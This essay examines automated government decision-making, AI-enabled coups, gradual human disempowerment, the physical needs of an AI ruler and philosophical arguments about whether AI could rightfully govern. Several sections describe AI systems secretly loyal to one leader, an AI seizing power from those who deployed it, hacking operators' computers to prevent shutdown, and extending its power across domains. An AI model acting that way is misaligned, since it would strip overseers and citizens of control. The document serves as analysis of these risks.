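Software already makes some decisions that no official can change on the spot. Australia uses an Integrated Assessment Tool to determine how much home care an older person receives. According to Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a think tank called the Centre for Public Integrity warned in November 2026 that the tool often underestimates what people need and that assessors cannot adjust a wrong result. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* describes a more generous use of automation in Estonia, which often pays benefits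 such as parental support without waiting for an application.

More advanced AI mostly advises. In China's "smart courts", software gives judges an analysis of the file, similar past rulings and a recommended outcome. The judge still signs the judgment, but judges who have to explain every departure from the recommendation may rarely depart from it. Albania's virtual minister, Diella, has even less power.

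The US government is automating quickly, partly because it has fewer officials. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, has cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. In April 2026 it announced a plan to automate a million hours of work a year, roughly the work of 500 full-time employees.

In September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, where people can ask questions of an AI that draws on more than 29,000 official websites. Geo News' *The state's new operating system* (2026) reports that the administration wants people to be able to use it to apply for benefits such as Social Security from early 2027, and for most passports by the end of that year. Taking an application is different from deciding it, but if the AI wrongly tells a widow she doesn't qualify, that may settle her case, because she won't apply. The Associated Press found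 on launch day that answers to politically sensitive questions changed within moments. The site runs on models from Google and xAI, so the government also depends on those two companies to run it.

The United Arab Emirates has gone further by bringing AI into lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to use AI to connect laws with court rulings and public services, track their effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make drafting up to 70% faster. It also announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. The country's rulers still enact the laws, though drafting them carries some power.

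### What the law requires

European law sets the strictest limits on fully automated decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for consent, contracts and laws that include safeguards. Germany's administrative procedure act allows a fully automated decision only if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion.

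An agency might try to avoid such rules by calling its software an adviser. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score relies heavily on it. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how their data led to the result, and that giving them a formula is not enough.

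Courts can also strike down a whole system, as a Dutch court did in 2020 with SyRI, which searched government data for people likely to commit welfare fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* quotes the judges' concern that SyRI might make biased links based on poverty or an immigrant background.

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so people usually rely on the constitutional right to due process. In 2019, a federal appeals court let such a claim proceed against Michigan officials over MiDAS. In guidance from April 2025, the White House told agencies to offer human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate, when they use AI in decisions with serious consequences.

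Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended one, with a clear route to review, published rules and algorithms, and a body to audit automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision making by government* counted 46 instances of existing legislation that authorise automated decisions, some of them without safeguards. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) warns that Senate committees will ask whether a proposed system would make discretionary decisions or apply fixed criteria too rigidly.

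Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) would create a general framework, but it was still before the lower house in November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) explains that privacy policies will have to include details of automated decisions from 10 December 2026. That may help a pensioner find out that software assessed her, but it won't improve the assessment.

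A right to human review is of little use unless the reviewer has the time, information and power to change the result. Michigan's staff were involved in thousands of bad findings, and Australia's aged-care assessors cannot change a result even when they can see it is wrong.

### Power without sovereignty

Robodebt could take a person's tax refund without any official reading the file. But none of the software was supreme by the override test, because governments could overrule it. A minister ended the use of averaging as sole proof of a debt with an announcement, Michigan's agency stopped automatic fraud findings, and the Dutch cabinet ended full repayment by decree. None of the programs could block these changes, and none had chosen its own aims.

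But the people with authority weren't necessarily exercising it. Successive Dutch ministers testified that they hadn't known how harshly their own officials were treating parents. They could have stopped this treatment at any time, but for years they didn't find out about it.

Automation also shifted power from some people to others. Under the old Australian system, a compliance officer could notice that a woman had lost her job in June and close the file. Robodebt took that choice away from compliance officers and gave more power to the few officials who wrote the rule. Similarly, assessors cannot override the aged-care tool, but the government can change or scrap it.

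## Force, labour and the need for human cooperation

The software behind Robodebt could raise a debt, but it couldn't physically remove a defaulter from his house. A government needs people to do that, and they can refuse. An AI ruler would have to keep such people willing or find machines to replace them.

### Why rulers have needed other people

In *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber (1919) defined a state as a human community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Anyone else may use force only as far as the state allows, as when a shopkeeper holds a thief until the police arrive. To keep the monopoly, a ruler needs obedient staff and material resources such as money, buildings and weapons. Weber thought that staff obey partly because they believe in the ruler's right to rule, but mainly because they fear losing their pay and social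 standing.

It also matters who owns the weapons. A feudal vassal brought his own equipment to war, so his lord had to share power with him. A modern state owns its soldiers' weapons, but a government that rents its AI from a company is partly back in the lord's position, because the company owns the equipment.

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume was surprised by how easily a few people govern many. He wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that "force is always on the side of the governed", so rulers have only opinion to support them. He used "opinion" to mean people's beliefs that the government is useful, that it has a right to power and that property deserves respect. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to persuade his mamelukes, the slave soldiers who kept him in power. He could not rule by fear alone, because one man can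 overpower only a few people himself and needs willing helpers to frighten everybody else.

Because a ruler depends on other people's cooperation, they can check his power by refusing it. In March 1920 rebel soldiers occupied Berlin and Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, declared himself chancellor of Germany. The legal government fled and called a general strike. Trains stopped, the city lost water and power, civil servants ignored Kapp's orders and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days. But refusal doesn't always protect the lawful government. The army's commanders had already refused to fire on the rebels.

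### Soldiers, workers and taxpayers

Machines have begun to replace some of the people who could refuse orders. Savage Minds describes the American military's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other data to find possible targets and suggest strikes. A handful of operators can now do in seconds work that required thousands of personnel two decades ago. An official said that daily output rose from fewer than 100 targets before Maven to more than 5,000 during the 2026 war with Iran. The Pentagon has asked for $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems in its 2027 budget.

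Any of those thousands of analysts might have questioned a target. But Maven is not fully autonomous, and the aircraft still need crews, mechanics and fuel. American troop numbers fell by 64% between 1968 and 2025, though most of the decline came long before modern AI. A ruler who feared disobedience would need to replace only the units that might refuse to act against a crowd, not the whole army.

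A strike puts pressure on a ruler only if the work stops. If AI systems had run Berlin's railways, waterworks and ministries in 1920, Kapp might have lasted longer. The pressure workers can apply depends more on which jobs they still have than on how many of them have jobs. A few hundred engineers who are the only people who know how to restart the electricity grid could put more pressure on a government than a million clerks whom software can replace.

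Taxpayers can move abroad, hide their income or demand a say in return for their money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that a state which lived on taxes from AI companies would have less need to listen to its citizens, and compares it to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison but wrongly claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens, who still have little say in how their countries are run. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so it seems to matter whether democracy or oil came first.

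*Token Taxes* proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their reason to care about citizens. The tax could pay for generous benefits, but it wouldn't restore the influence citizens had over the state as taxpayers, because the money would come from the AI industry.

### Coups that need almost nobody

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a country, including an established democracy. Their argument has roughly four premises:

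- A coup has always needed many people to take part and many more to stand aside.
- AI systems will become able to do the work of those people.
- Whoever controls an AI system can make it loyal to one leader, while a soldier also has a conscience, a family and an oath to the constitution.
- A few officials or company executives may control the most capable systems.

A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build systems that are secretly loyal to her and sell them to governments. Or a small group could keep the best AI to itself and gain an advantage in strategy, weapons and persuasion. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against using AI in these ways, audits for hidden loyalties, and several independent suppliers for important government systems.

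Human coups have often succeeded with a few battalions because everyone else waited to see who would win. The plotters might therefore not have to defeat the rest of the army, even though it would have weapons and perhaps AI of its own. Kapp got past the army, but the strike and the civil servants defeated him, so a modern Kapp would also need AI that could run the trains and the central bank.

The AI might also refuse. Anthropic's constitution asks its Claude models to see themselves as some of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed. The blog Astral Codex Ten goes further and suggests AI soldiers loyal to democracy. A model that reliably refused would restore the check that human soldiers provide, but only while nobody could retrain it to obey. The argument therefore depends mainly on its third premise, which is probably true of anyone who has complete control over training.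 That is why it matters so much how many people share that control.

A plotter would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing *AI-enabled coups*, points out that someone who uses AI to seize power can't easily also use people to keep the AI in check. If the systems had aims of their own, the plotter would have made it very easy for them to take power instead. The commenter adds that if the AI did put the plotter in power, that would be some evidence that its makers had succeeded in aligning it.

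### Losing control a little at a time

Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that can arise without anyone plotting it. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, so a state that wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has a reason to educate people and give them rights.

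The next premise is that both kinds of influence weaken as AI does more of the work. Workers lose bargaining power and income, and the state loses its reason to invest in them. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. The damage also spreads, because wealth buys political influence, which brings more wealth. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events, even if each AI system did what its operators asked.

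Competition drives the process. A company that waits for a human to approve every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and the same is true of armies. People could therefore see what was happening and still have trouble stopping it, because whoever slowed down first would be at a disadvantage.

There is fairly good evidence that states treat people better when they need them. It is less certain that people whose influence weakens would lose it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on AI is not enough for permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence.

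Arbel and colleagues, who want to let AI systems run companies, reply that people would keep the vote and could tax and regulate those companies. Kulveit and colleagues answer that this shifts the burden to the state. If people live on government payments, the state has economic power over them, and they need it to stay responsive when it has less reason to be. This is a good argument against treating redistribution as a complete solution, but it doesn't show that the vote would stop working.

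Tom Davidson objects in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that a slow problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with powerful AI to help them. He considers AI takeovers and AI-enabled coups more urgent, because it may be too late to respond once they become obvious. He also thinks well-aligned AI might handle hard decisions better than selfish or incompetent human leaders.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for showing a society that moves towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, but real societies also have loops that counteract the harm, such as protest movements. Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps set off by the mere expectation of what is coming. This seems right about how people behave, but the success of their resistance may depend on when it starts,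 because a strike against automation works best before the automation is finished.

Both sides can cite British history as a precedent. Tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how much they take or where it goes. People might similarly end up as the nominal owners of a state that AI runs. But it took force to reduce the power of British kings. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him beheaded, and his son James II fled the country. Much of the peaceful transfer of power came later, when everyone knew the king would lose a fight.

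### A dictator, an AI or nobody

A coup and a slow loss of control could lead to three different outcomes, and only one of them is an AI sovereign.

A human dictator might rule through AI soldiers and officials. By the override test, he is the sovereign and they are his staff as long as he can cancel their orders and shut them down. This is true no matter how many of them there are or how little he understands of their work.

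An AI might hold supreme power itself. This could happen in a dictatorship without a second coup if the dictator lost the ability to control his AI enforcers. Hume's example of Egypt is apt because the mamelukes killed their sultan in 1250 and then ruled the country for more than 250 years.

Institutions might also drift until nobody controls them. Ministers might approve whatever their AI systems recommend, while the systems follow targets set by an earlier government and companies respond to one another's software. If voters could still change this, they remain sovereign and are just not using their power. If neither they nor any AI could change it, the country has no sovereign, even if it still collects taxes and has a police force.

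### What an AI ruler would need

An AI that replaced soldiers and officials would still run on physical equipment, and people now supply and maintain nearly all of it. The table gives rough estimates of how long an AI could keep running if people stopped doing this work.

| Need | Who supplies it now | How long the AI could do without them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Specialised factories, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea | Years, using the chips it already has |
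| Electricity | Fuel suppliers, power-station crews and grid engineers | A few days on typical backup generators; longer with its own solar or hydroelectric power |
| Repair | Technicians who replace failed parts | Months or years, with fewer working machines over time |
| Networks | Engineers on land and crews of cable ships at sea | Until important links fail |
| Compliance | Nearly everybody | Depends on how many people it can force |

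Chips are the hardest to replace. Making the most advanced ones requires machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and ASML relies on thousands of suppliers. An AI that ruled one country would need several others to cooperate, or would have to conquer them.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives some idea of how often such equipment breaks. During 54 days of training a model on about 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times, or about once every three hours. Software restarted most of the runs without much human help. Around 200 of the faults involved a chip or its memory. If each had permanently disabled a chip, the system would have lost about 8% of its chips a year, and half of them in eight years. Pumps, transformers and backup batteries might fail sooner.

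Most people comply without thinking, so their compliance is easy to overlook. An AI with a small robot police force would rely on that habit even more than a government with a large human police force does.

### Robots, persuasion and hacking

To be independent of people, an AI system would mainly need robots. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. The world has more than three billion workers. Most industrial robots repeat a few movements in a fixed place. In 2025 a humanoid robot from the company Figure loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over about eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Figure reported that the robot's forearm failed most often, and the company's engineers redesigned that part.

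To rule without human labour, an AI would need enough robots that could rebuild a substation after a storm, mine copper and make replacement robot forearms. Robots are quickly becoming more versatile, and factory work is a real step towards that independence, but loading parts is still a long way from doing all of these jobs.

Persuasion would help an AI ruler win what Hume called opinion, whereas robots would reduce its need for opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political questions with AI models. Further training in persuasion made the models up to 51% more persuasive, though the methods that raised persuasiveness tended to make their claims less accurate. But changing someone's answer to a survey question is much easier than getting a soldier to fire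 on a crowd, and an AI ruler that could persuade soldiers would still depend on them.

AI has made faster progress in hacking. Savage Minds recounts that in 2025 a group probably backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into several. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people involved at only a few decision points. Models have since become much better at hacking.

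Of the three abilities, hacking most directly affects whether operators could stop an AI, because operators give most of their orders through computers. It does much less to make the AI independent of human labour. An AI that broke into a power company's network might be able to turn off a city's lights, but people would still have to deliver fuel and replace burnt-out transformers. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their systems.

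### Bargaining with an AI that needs nobody

Some people hope that humans and AI will stay on good terms because each needs the other. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, tests this hope with a model in which people receive a share x of a fixed stock of resources and an AI gets the rest. With AI, people can produce s times as much from the same resources, so they need a share of 1/s to be as well off as they were before AI.

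The AI is fully productive only if people receive at least a minimum share m, which keeps their labour and institutions going. Otherwise its productivity falls to a fraction θ, which measures its independence. If θ is 0 it can do nothing without people, and if θ is 1 it doesn't need them. An AI that cares nothing for people can still gain from a deal that leaves them better off than before if, and only if,

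θ < 1 − max(m, 1/s).

Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive, and people need 10% of them to keep working. To be as well off as before, people need 20%. If the AI gives them that share, it keeps 80% of the resources at full productivity, which is better for it than having everything at productivity θ only if θ is below 0.8. If θ is higher, the AI has no self-interested reason to offer people that much. Even if θ is lower, an AI in a strong bargaining position might offer them less.

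People could also keep their share by threatening to do damage. In the same example, if the AI needed nobody, they would have to be able to destroy more than 20% of its output. That gets harder as the output grows, because cutting one power line removes a smaller share of a larger system's output. Mohseni concludes that once people lose both kinds of leverage, they will stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about their welfare.

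The mathematics holds, but Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI will need people less. That assumption could fail if new jobs for people kept appearing. Others argue that an AI that didn't need people would have less reason to harm them, though it might still want their land and electricity. If the AI has no goals of its own, the model applies to whoever controls it, so a dictator with a robot workforce could treat his subjects the same way.

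The change is also hard to manage by agreement. An AI that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to, and neither can its owner. People who expect to lose their leverage therefore have a reason to use it early.

### How fast this could happen

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. For example, a drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly an AI discovers it. Their argument builds on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

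Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve. Much of governing is open-ended, and so is keeping a country's infrastructure working through a bad winter.

This argument is a strong reply to anyone who expects an AI to become independent of people once it is clever enough. Factories, mines and power lines take years to build, and people will decide whether to build many of them. The argument is a weaker reply to someone who fears a coup, because a president already commands the army. A few thousand armed machines might be enough for him, so he wouldn't have to wait for the rest of the economy to change.

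Institutions also protect people partly by being slow. An officer who insists on a written order before sending troops into a city delays his government, and so does a regulator who insists on another drug trial. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions so people get the benefits of AI sooner. Reformers would have to distinguish delays that only waste time from those that give someone a chance to refuse.

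## Whether governing better gives a right to govern

An AI with a robot police force could make people pay taxes, but they would owe the money only if the AI had a right to rule. The obvious argument for such a right is that the AI would govern better than people do. Philosophers call rule by the most knowledgeable "epistocracy". Plato wanted philosophers to be kings, and the American philosopher Jason Brennan has argued for limiting the political power of badly informed voters. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes rule by a superintelligence as the logical conclusion of this argument.

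### Authority as a service

The strongest form of the argument uses a theory that has nothing to do with machines. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority earns its position by helping people do what they already have good reason to do. It has to meet three conditions:

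- People conform better to the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority's orders than by following their own judgement. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.
- On the matter in question, getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself.
- People can know that the authority is legitimate, which, as Placani explains in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, means that they can form reliable beliefs about it.

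Suppose an AI is reliably better than people at tax policy. A woman in the port has reason to pay her fair share of the flood wall whether or not any law requires it. To work out her share, she would need to know what the wall costs and what everyone else earns, and she would be tempted to underestimate it. The AI has the figures and sends her a bill for 900 a year. If she and her neighbours pay their bills, they come closer to doing what they should have done anyway, so the AI meets the first condition.

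Raz thought that an order from such an authority pre-empts the subject's own judgement. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes his view that the order should not be added to the other reasons but should "replace some of them". The AI has already taken the cost of the wall into account, so the woman would count it twice if she weighed it again.

She can be right more often by deferring to the AI. Suppose each tax question has two possible answers, the AI is right 90% of the time, she is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If she always follows the AI, she is right 90% of the time. If she follows her own view in a random half of the cases where they disagree, she is right only 80% of the time.

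But she may be able to tell which disagreements are worth pursuing. A bill for 900,000, for example, probably has a misplaced decimal point. Quigley argues that a habit of obeying the state, which people can break when something looks wrong, is likely to produce better results than complete deference. If so, the service conception, which justifies authority by its results, would support the habit rather than complete deference. If people obeyed an AI in this way, it would be more like a trusted adviser than an authority in Raz's sense.

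The AI may also be better at one part of taxation than another. It can be the best judge of what tax rates should be and still not know what a particular woman earned in June. Many of Robodebt's targets knew their own earnings better than the department did, so on Raz's account they had no duty to accept its figures.

Raz's condition about deciding for oneself rules out some orders. An AI that was excellent at predicting happy marriages would still have no right to tell anyone whom to marry, because choosing is part of what makes a marriage worth having. Nobody needs to set her own tax bill in the same way. But a people might have reason to decide its taxes together, even if it decides them somewhat worse than the AI would. Raz's condition is about individuals, but it seems natural to extend it to groups, and if we do, skill at tax policy alone would not give the AI authority. A defender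 of the AI can reply that one voter among millions hardly decides anything now.

Even if the argument works for taxes, it gives the AI less than sovereignty. Raz thought a government's authority could vary by person and by subject. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he suggested that a government might have no authority over an expert pharmacologist on the safety of drugs, since she knows more than it does. An AI would likewise have authority only over the people it outperformed, on the subjects where it outperformed them. If it were better than everybody at nearly everything, its authority might cover most of what governments do.

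Suppose a neighbouring country invades, abolishes the parliament and installs an AI that sets better taxes than the parliament did. Under the service conception, people seem to have a duty to obey the AI if they do better by obeying it. Raz considered whether political authority also needs a special bond between government and governed, perhaps through consent or membership, but the service conception doesn't require one. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails to capture what makes a democracy's authority legitimate. The invader example suggests that it also matters who gives the orders.

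### Being right and being boss

The American philosopher David Estlund asks anyone who claims power because of their knowledge, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A dietitian may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to order him to eat it. Estlund calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy.

Raz has a partial answer. People may reasonably want to choose their own dinners, whereas a man who underpays his tax leaves other people to pay for the wall. But this shows only that he has a duty to pay, and somebody else might be entitled to collect the tax. The philosopher Stephen Darwall makes a related point about financial advice. A saver may have every reason to follow an expert's advice exactly, but the expert still has no standing to demand that she follow it or to blame her if she doesn't.

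Estlund himself holds that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept. He argues that people can reasonably reject any proposed list of wise rulers, because the wise may share biases that nobody has yet identified. There is some reason to suspect an AI of such biases too, since a company chose its training examples. But it would be harder to call this suspicion reasonable if independent investigators had looked for hidden biases for twenty years and found none.

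Rost reports that the philosopher Daniel Viehoff rejects experts' claims to authority without questioning their expertise. Such an argument would still work against an AI that never made a mistake.

### Equality under a ruler who is nobody

Arguments from democratic equality are of this kind. Thomas Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. People disagree about what is good for society and tend to favour their own interests, so Christiano thinks public equality requires giving everyone an equal say. Niko Kolodny starts from the complaint people have against standing below someone else in a hierarchy. A lord's tenants are still his inferiors even if he manages their affairs better than they would and never raises their rents.

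It isn't obvious that a person can be the social inferior of a machine. A storm can force a whole town to leave without becoming the townspeople's social superior. If an AI ruler is more like a storm than a lord, its subjects are social equals, perhaps more so than they are under a president. This may be the best argument an egalitarian could make for AI rule.

One weakness of the argument is that people may control the AI. If a company's engineers choose its aims, everyone else is subordinate to those engineers. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask what is wrong with letting experts choose. They think it is more promising to object that the experts would illegitimately coerce the AI's users than that they would have illegitimate authority over them. The coercion objection requires showing, among other things, that an AI's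 aims can coerce its users. That is hard to show for a chatbot, which people can close, but easy for an AI that collects taxes.

The comparison with a storm also fails in one respect, because a sovereign AI would claim that people owe it obedience. The more its defenders insist that the AI is only a mechanism, the harder it is to explain why people should treat its word as binding. If they say instead that it weighs reasons and issues commands as a ruler does, it begins to look like a superior.

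Other objections don't depend on whether the ruler is a person. The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and an agent dominates people if it can interfere in their lives at will, even if it never does. A company can dominate its workers in this sense, and so could an AI with aims of its own. Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, adds collective self-determination, which depends partly on how far a community lives under social structures, including impersonal ones, that it didn't choose. Under an AI, everyone might be equal because nobody had any say, and a community could reasonably object to having no say without feeling inferior to anyone.

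Kolodny's complaint is therefore much weaker if the AI isn't a person and nobody controls it. But the objection that people have lost control of their common life applies just as well to a machine.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, gives the best-known argument that software can undermine a government's legitimacy. He is writing about systems in which algorithms organise public decisions, often with officials still involved, and not about machines that seize power. He begins with an argument for epistocracy that Estlund set out in order to resist it:

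1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge public decision-making partly by its outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others how to reach the good outcomes.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power.
4. Decisions are therefore more likely to be legitimate when a knowledgeable elite makes them.

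Danaher points out that people could favour algorithms for the same reason. His own argument then runs:

5. A legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
6. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for both.
7. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Premise 5 is the one an admirer of AI government would reject. Danaher defends a mixed view, on which both outcomes and procedures matter. Someone who cared only about outcomes might have to approve of treating witnesses cruelly if it produced more accurate verdicts, while someone who cared only about procedure might have to approve of a respectful process that reliably led to disaster.

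Danaher illustrates premise 6 with Amazon's warehouses, where software assigns each item to any free shelf space. Workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything unless the software directs them. He thinks government could become similarly hard for citizens to understand. If a program picks out likely tax evaders, citizens must, in his view, be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses rather than just be told what it does, though they needn't follow every calculation. Trade secrets, machine learning and the way programs build on other programs make those factors difficult to examine and challenge.

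Danaher considers two responses. The first is resistance, which means blocking or dismantling the systems. He doubts that this is practical, since people use them every day without noticing, and he isn't sure that it is right. Tax agencies are short of staff, and software can find evasion that they would miss. Software might also be fairer, because officials have prejudices of their own. Danaher doesn't fully accept this argument, because programmers can build prejudice into software. The Dutch benefits model was a good later example.

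Accommodation means keeping the systems and finding some way for people to go on taking part.

| Proposal | Why Danaher doubts it |
|---|---|
| Have people review the software's decisions | Reviewers may not understand the software, and if only experts do, the experts become a new elite |
| Improve people's reasoning with drugs or implants | Modest improvements would leave people far behind software that sorts billions of records |
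| Let citizens record what officials do | Recordings don't explain how the software reached its answer |
| Give everyone an AI assistant | People would depend on whoever built the assistants, and might get the best results by deferring to them |
| Connect human minds to the software | This is speculative, and might leave no separate individuals whose participation needs protecting |

Danaher's best hope is to combine review with enhancement. The law would allow only software that the ablest people could understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to their level. He admits that the technology may not arrive in time. His doubts about assistants seem sound. An assistant that explains the tax code in plain words could help a shopkeeper a lot, but she would have to trust the explanation without checking it.

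### Two replies to Danaher

Danaher treats opacity as a defect in itself. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that it is a defect only because of its consequences. When officials govern in secret, they violate the public's rights and their own obligations to the public. Algorithms don't seem to be subject to those obligations in the same way, so the standards for human rulers apply to them with less force. Volkov concludes that anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new basis for that view.

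People who choose to use software to make decisions still have duties to the people they decide about. An abstract on the website Private Law Theory argues that using opaque systems sometimes violates duties of consideration. A parole board, for example, still has a duty to consider a prisoner's case if it hands the case to a program.

Volkov's point is more interesting when no human being is in charge. But if an AI can't have duties, it may not be able to have a right to rule either. A flood, for example, has no duties, so it can't treat the port unjustly, and it has no authority over the port. Hobbes's sovereign may be a counterexample, since he has a right to command his subjects but owes them nothing. His right comes from those subjects, though, so he doesn't help the case for an AI that nobody has authorised.

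In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) accepts that opacity matters but thinks Danaher's fifth premise is too strict. He suggests that a lack of understanding and participation is a reason to think a decision less legitimate, but that other reasons may outweigh it. He first strengthens the worry about opacity by comparing a government that says anyone could understand its algorithm after years of study to a city that holds a public consultation, open to everyone, at a place people can reach only by helicopter.

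Chomanski then asks what the alternative is. His example is Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases, wants to please the nobles, and is harsher when she is hungry. A sage who never explains herself begins to advise her, and independent auditors find that Oona's verdicts become more accurate. Later they find that the sage would be even more accurate alone, so Oona defers to her whenever the two disagree. Chomanski thinks we should welcome each step, although the reasons for the verdicts become harder to see. Real judges are opaque too. In one study of bail, judges said they considered defendants' ties to the community, but in practice they followed the prosecutors' recommendations.

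This is a good reply to anyone who compares a real machine with an ideal judge, but a weaker defence of AI rulers, because the story starts with a monarchy. Oona's subjects didn't elect her and can't remove her, so they have no democratic control to lose when the sage takes over. The auditors' question is also fairly clear, since a defendant either committed the crime or didn't. Auditors couldn't check in the same way whether the tax on the port is fair.

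### The duty to explain

Lazar agrees with Danaher that people must be able to understand how others govern them, but gives a different reason. He thinks justifying power involves three questions: what it is for, how the powerful use it, and who is using it. Good results answer only the first. Lazar rejects the view that competence gives a right to rule, even when the competent also follow proper procedures. On the account he relies on, rulers have that right because the people they rule have authorised them.

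Authorisation helps to restore equality. A minister has power over the citizens, but they gave it to her, and they can set limits and replace her if she breaks them. For this to work, they must be able to find out whether she is keeping to the limits. Lazar calls this a publicity requirement, under which the powerful must explain their decisions to the whole political community as well as to the person affected. A state that did everything correctly but in complete secrecy would fail the requirement.

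Lazar goes further and says that people who can't tell whether their rulers treat them as equals are not being treated as equals. This seems too strong, since a clerk who can't see her colleagues' pay may still earn the same as they do. But she has no assurance of this, and she would have trouble complaining if her pay stopped matching theirs, which is enough for Lazar's main argument.

Some explanations would leave people worse off. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* examines explanations of what would have changed a person's result, such as having more money in the bank. They help her get what she wants, but she has to take them on trust, and they give the state a new way of directing her life. If parents learned from such an explanation that they could keep their child by moving house, most would feel they had to move. Publishing every technical detail of the model, on the other hand, mainly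 empowers the experts who can read them.

Pamuk proposes that governments justify the system as a whole, in terms the public can understand and by standards set through politics. An AI tax authority would then have to explain why the port pays more than the farmers. Telling a shopkeeper that she would owe less if she moved inland wouldn't be enough.

### When the ruler is far cleverer than the ruled

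All this assumes there is an explanation people could follow. Rost distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to see a system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where they could see all of it and still not understand it. Better engineering may fix opacity. But if a superintelligence governs well because it thinks in ways that people can't, making its reasoning simple enough to follow might remove that advantage.

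Rost tests a fairly modest arrangement in which the AI tries to do its job, has power over one limited area, and needs periodic reauthorisation, and human institutions can legally override it. Even so, Rost finds built-in failures on four of six tests. Better institutions might deal with two of them, the AI's tendency to extend its power to more areas and the danger of relying on a single system. The other two, how to justify power to people who can't follow the reasons and how to prevent domination by a far more capable agent, would need new political theory.

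If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor, see whether prices are rising and appoint somebody else, so one check can fail while the others work. Rost argues that with a superintelligence the checks would tend to fail together, since each depends on somebody being able to judge how well the system is doing.

This is also a difficulty for the service conception, under which people have to assess the authority's record but don't have to follow its reasoning. An AI that sets taxes changes the whole economy, so nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. It might also be able to improve the statistics without improving anything else. A country could keep two provinces under human-made taxes for comparison and have people collect the figures. That would help people judge the AI's effect on employment or revenue, but it would help much less in judging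 fairness.

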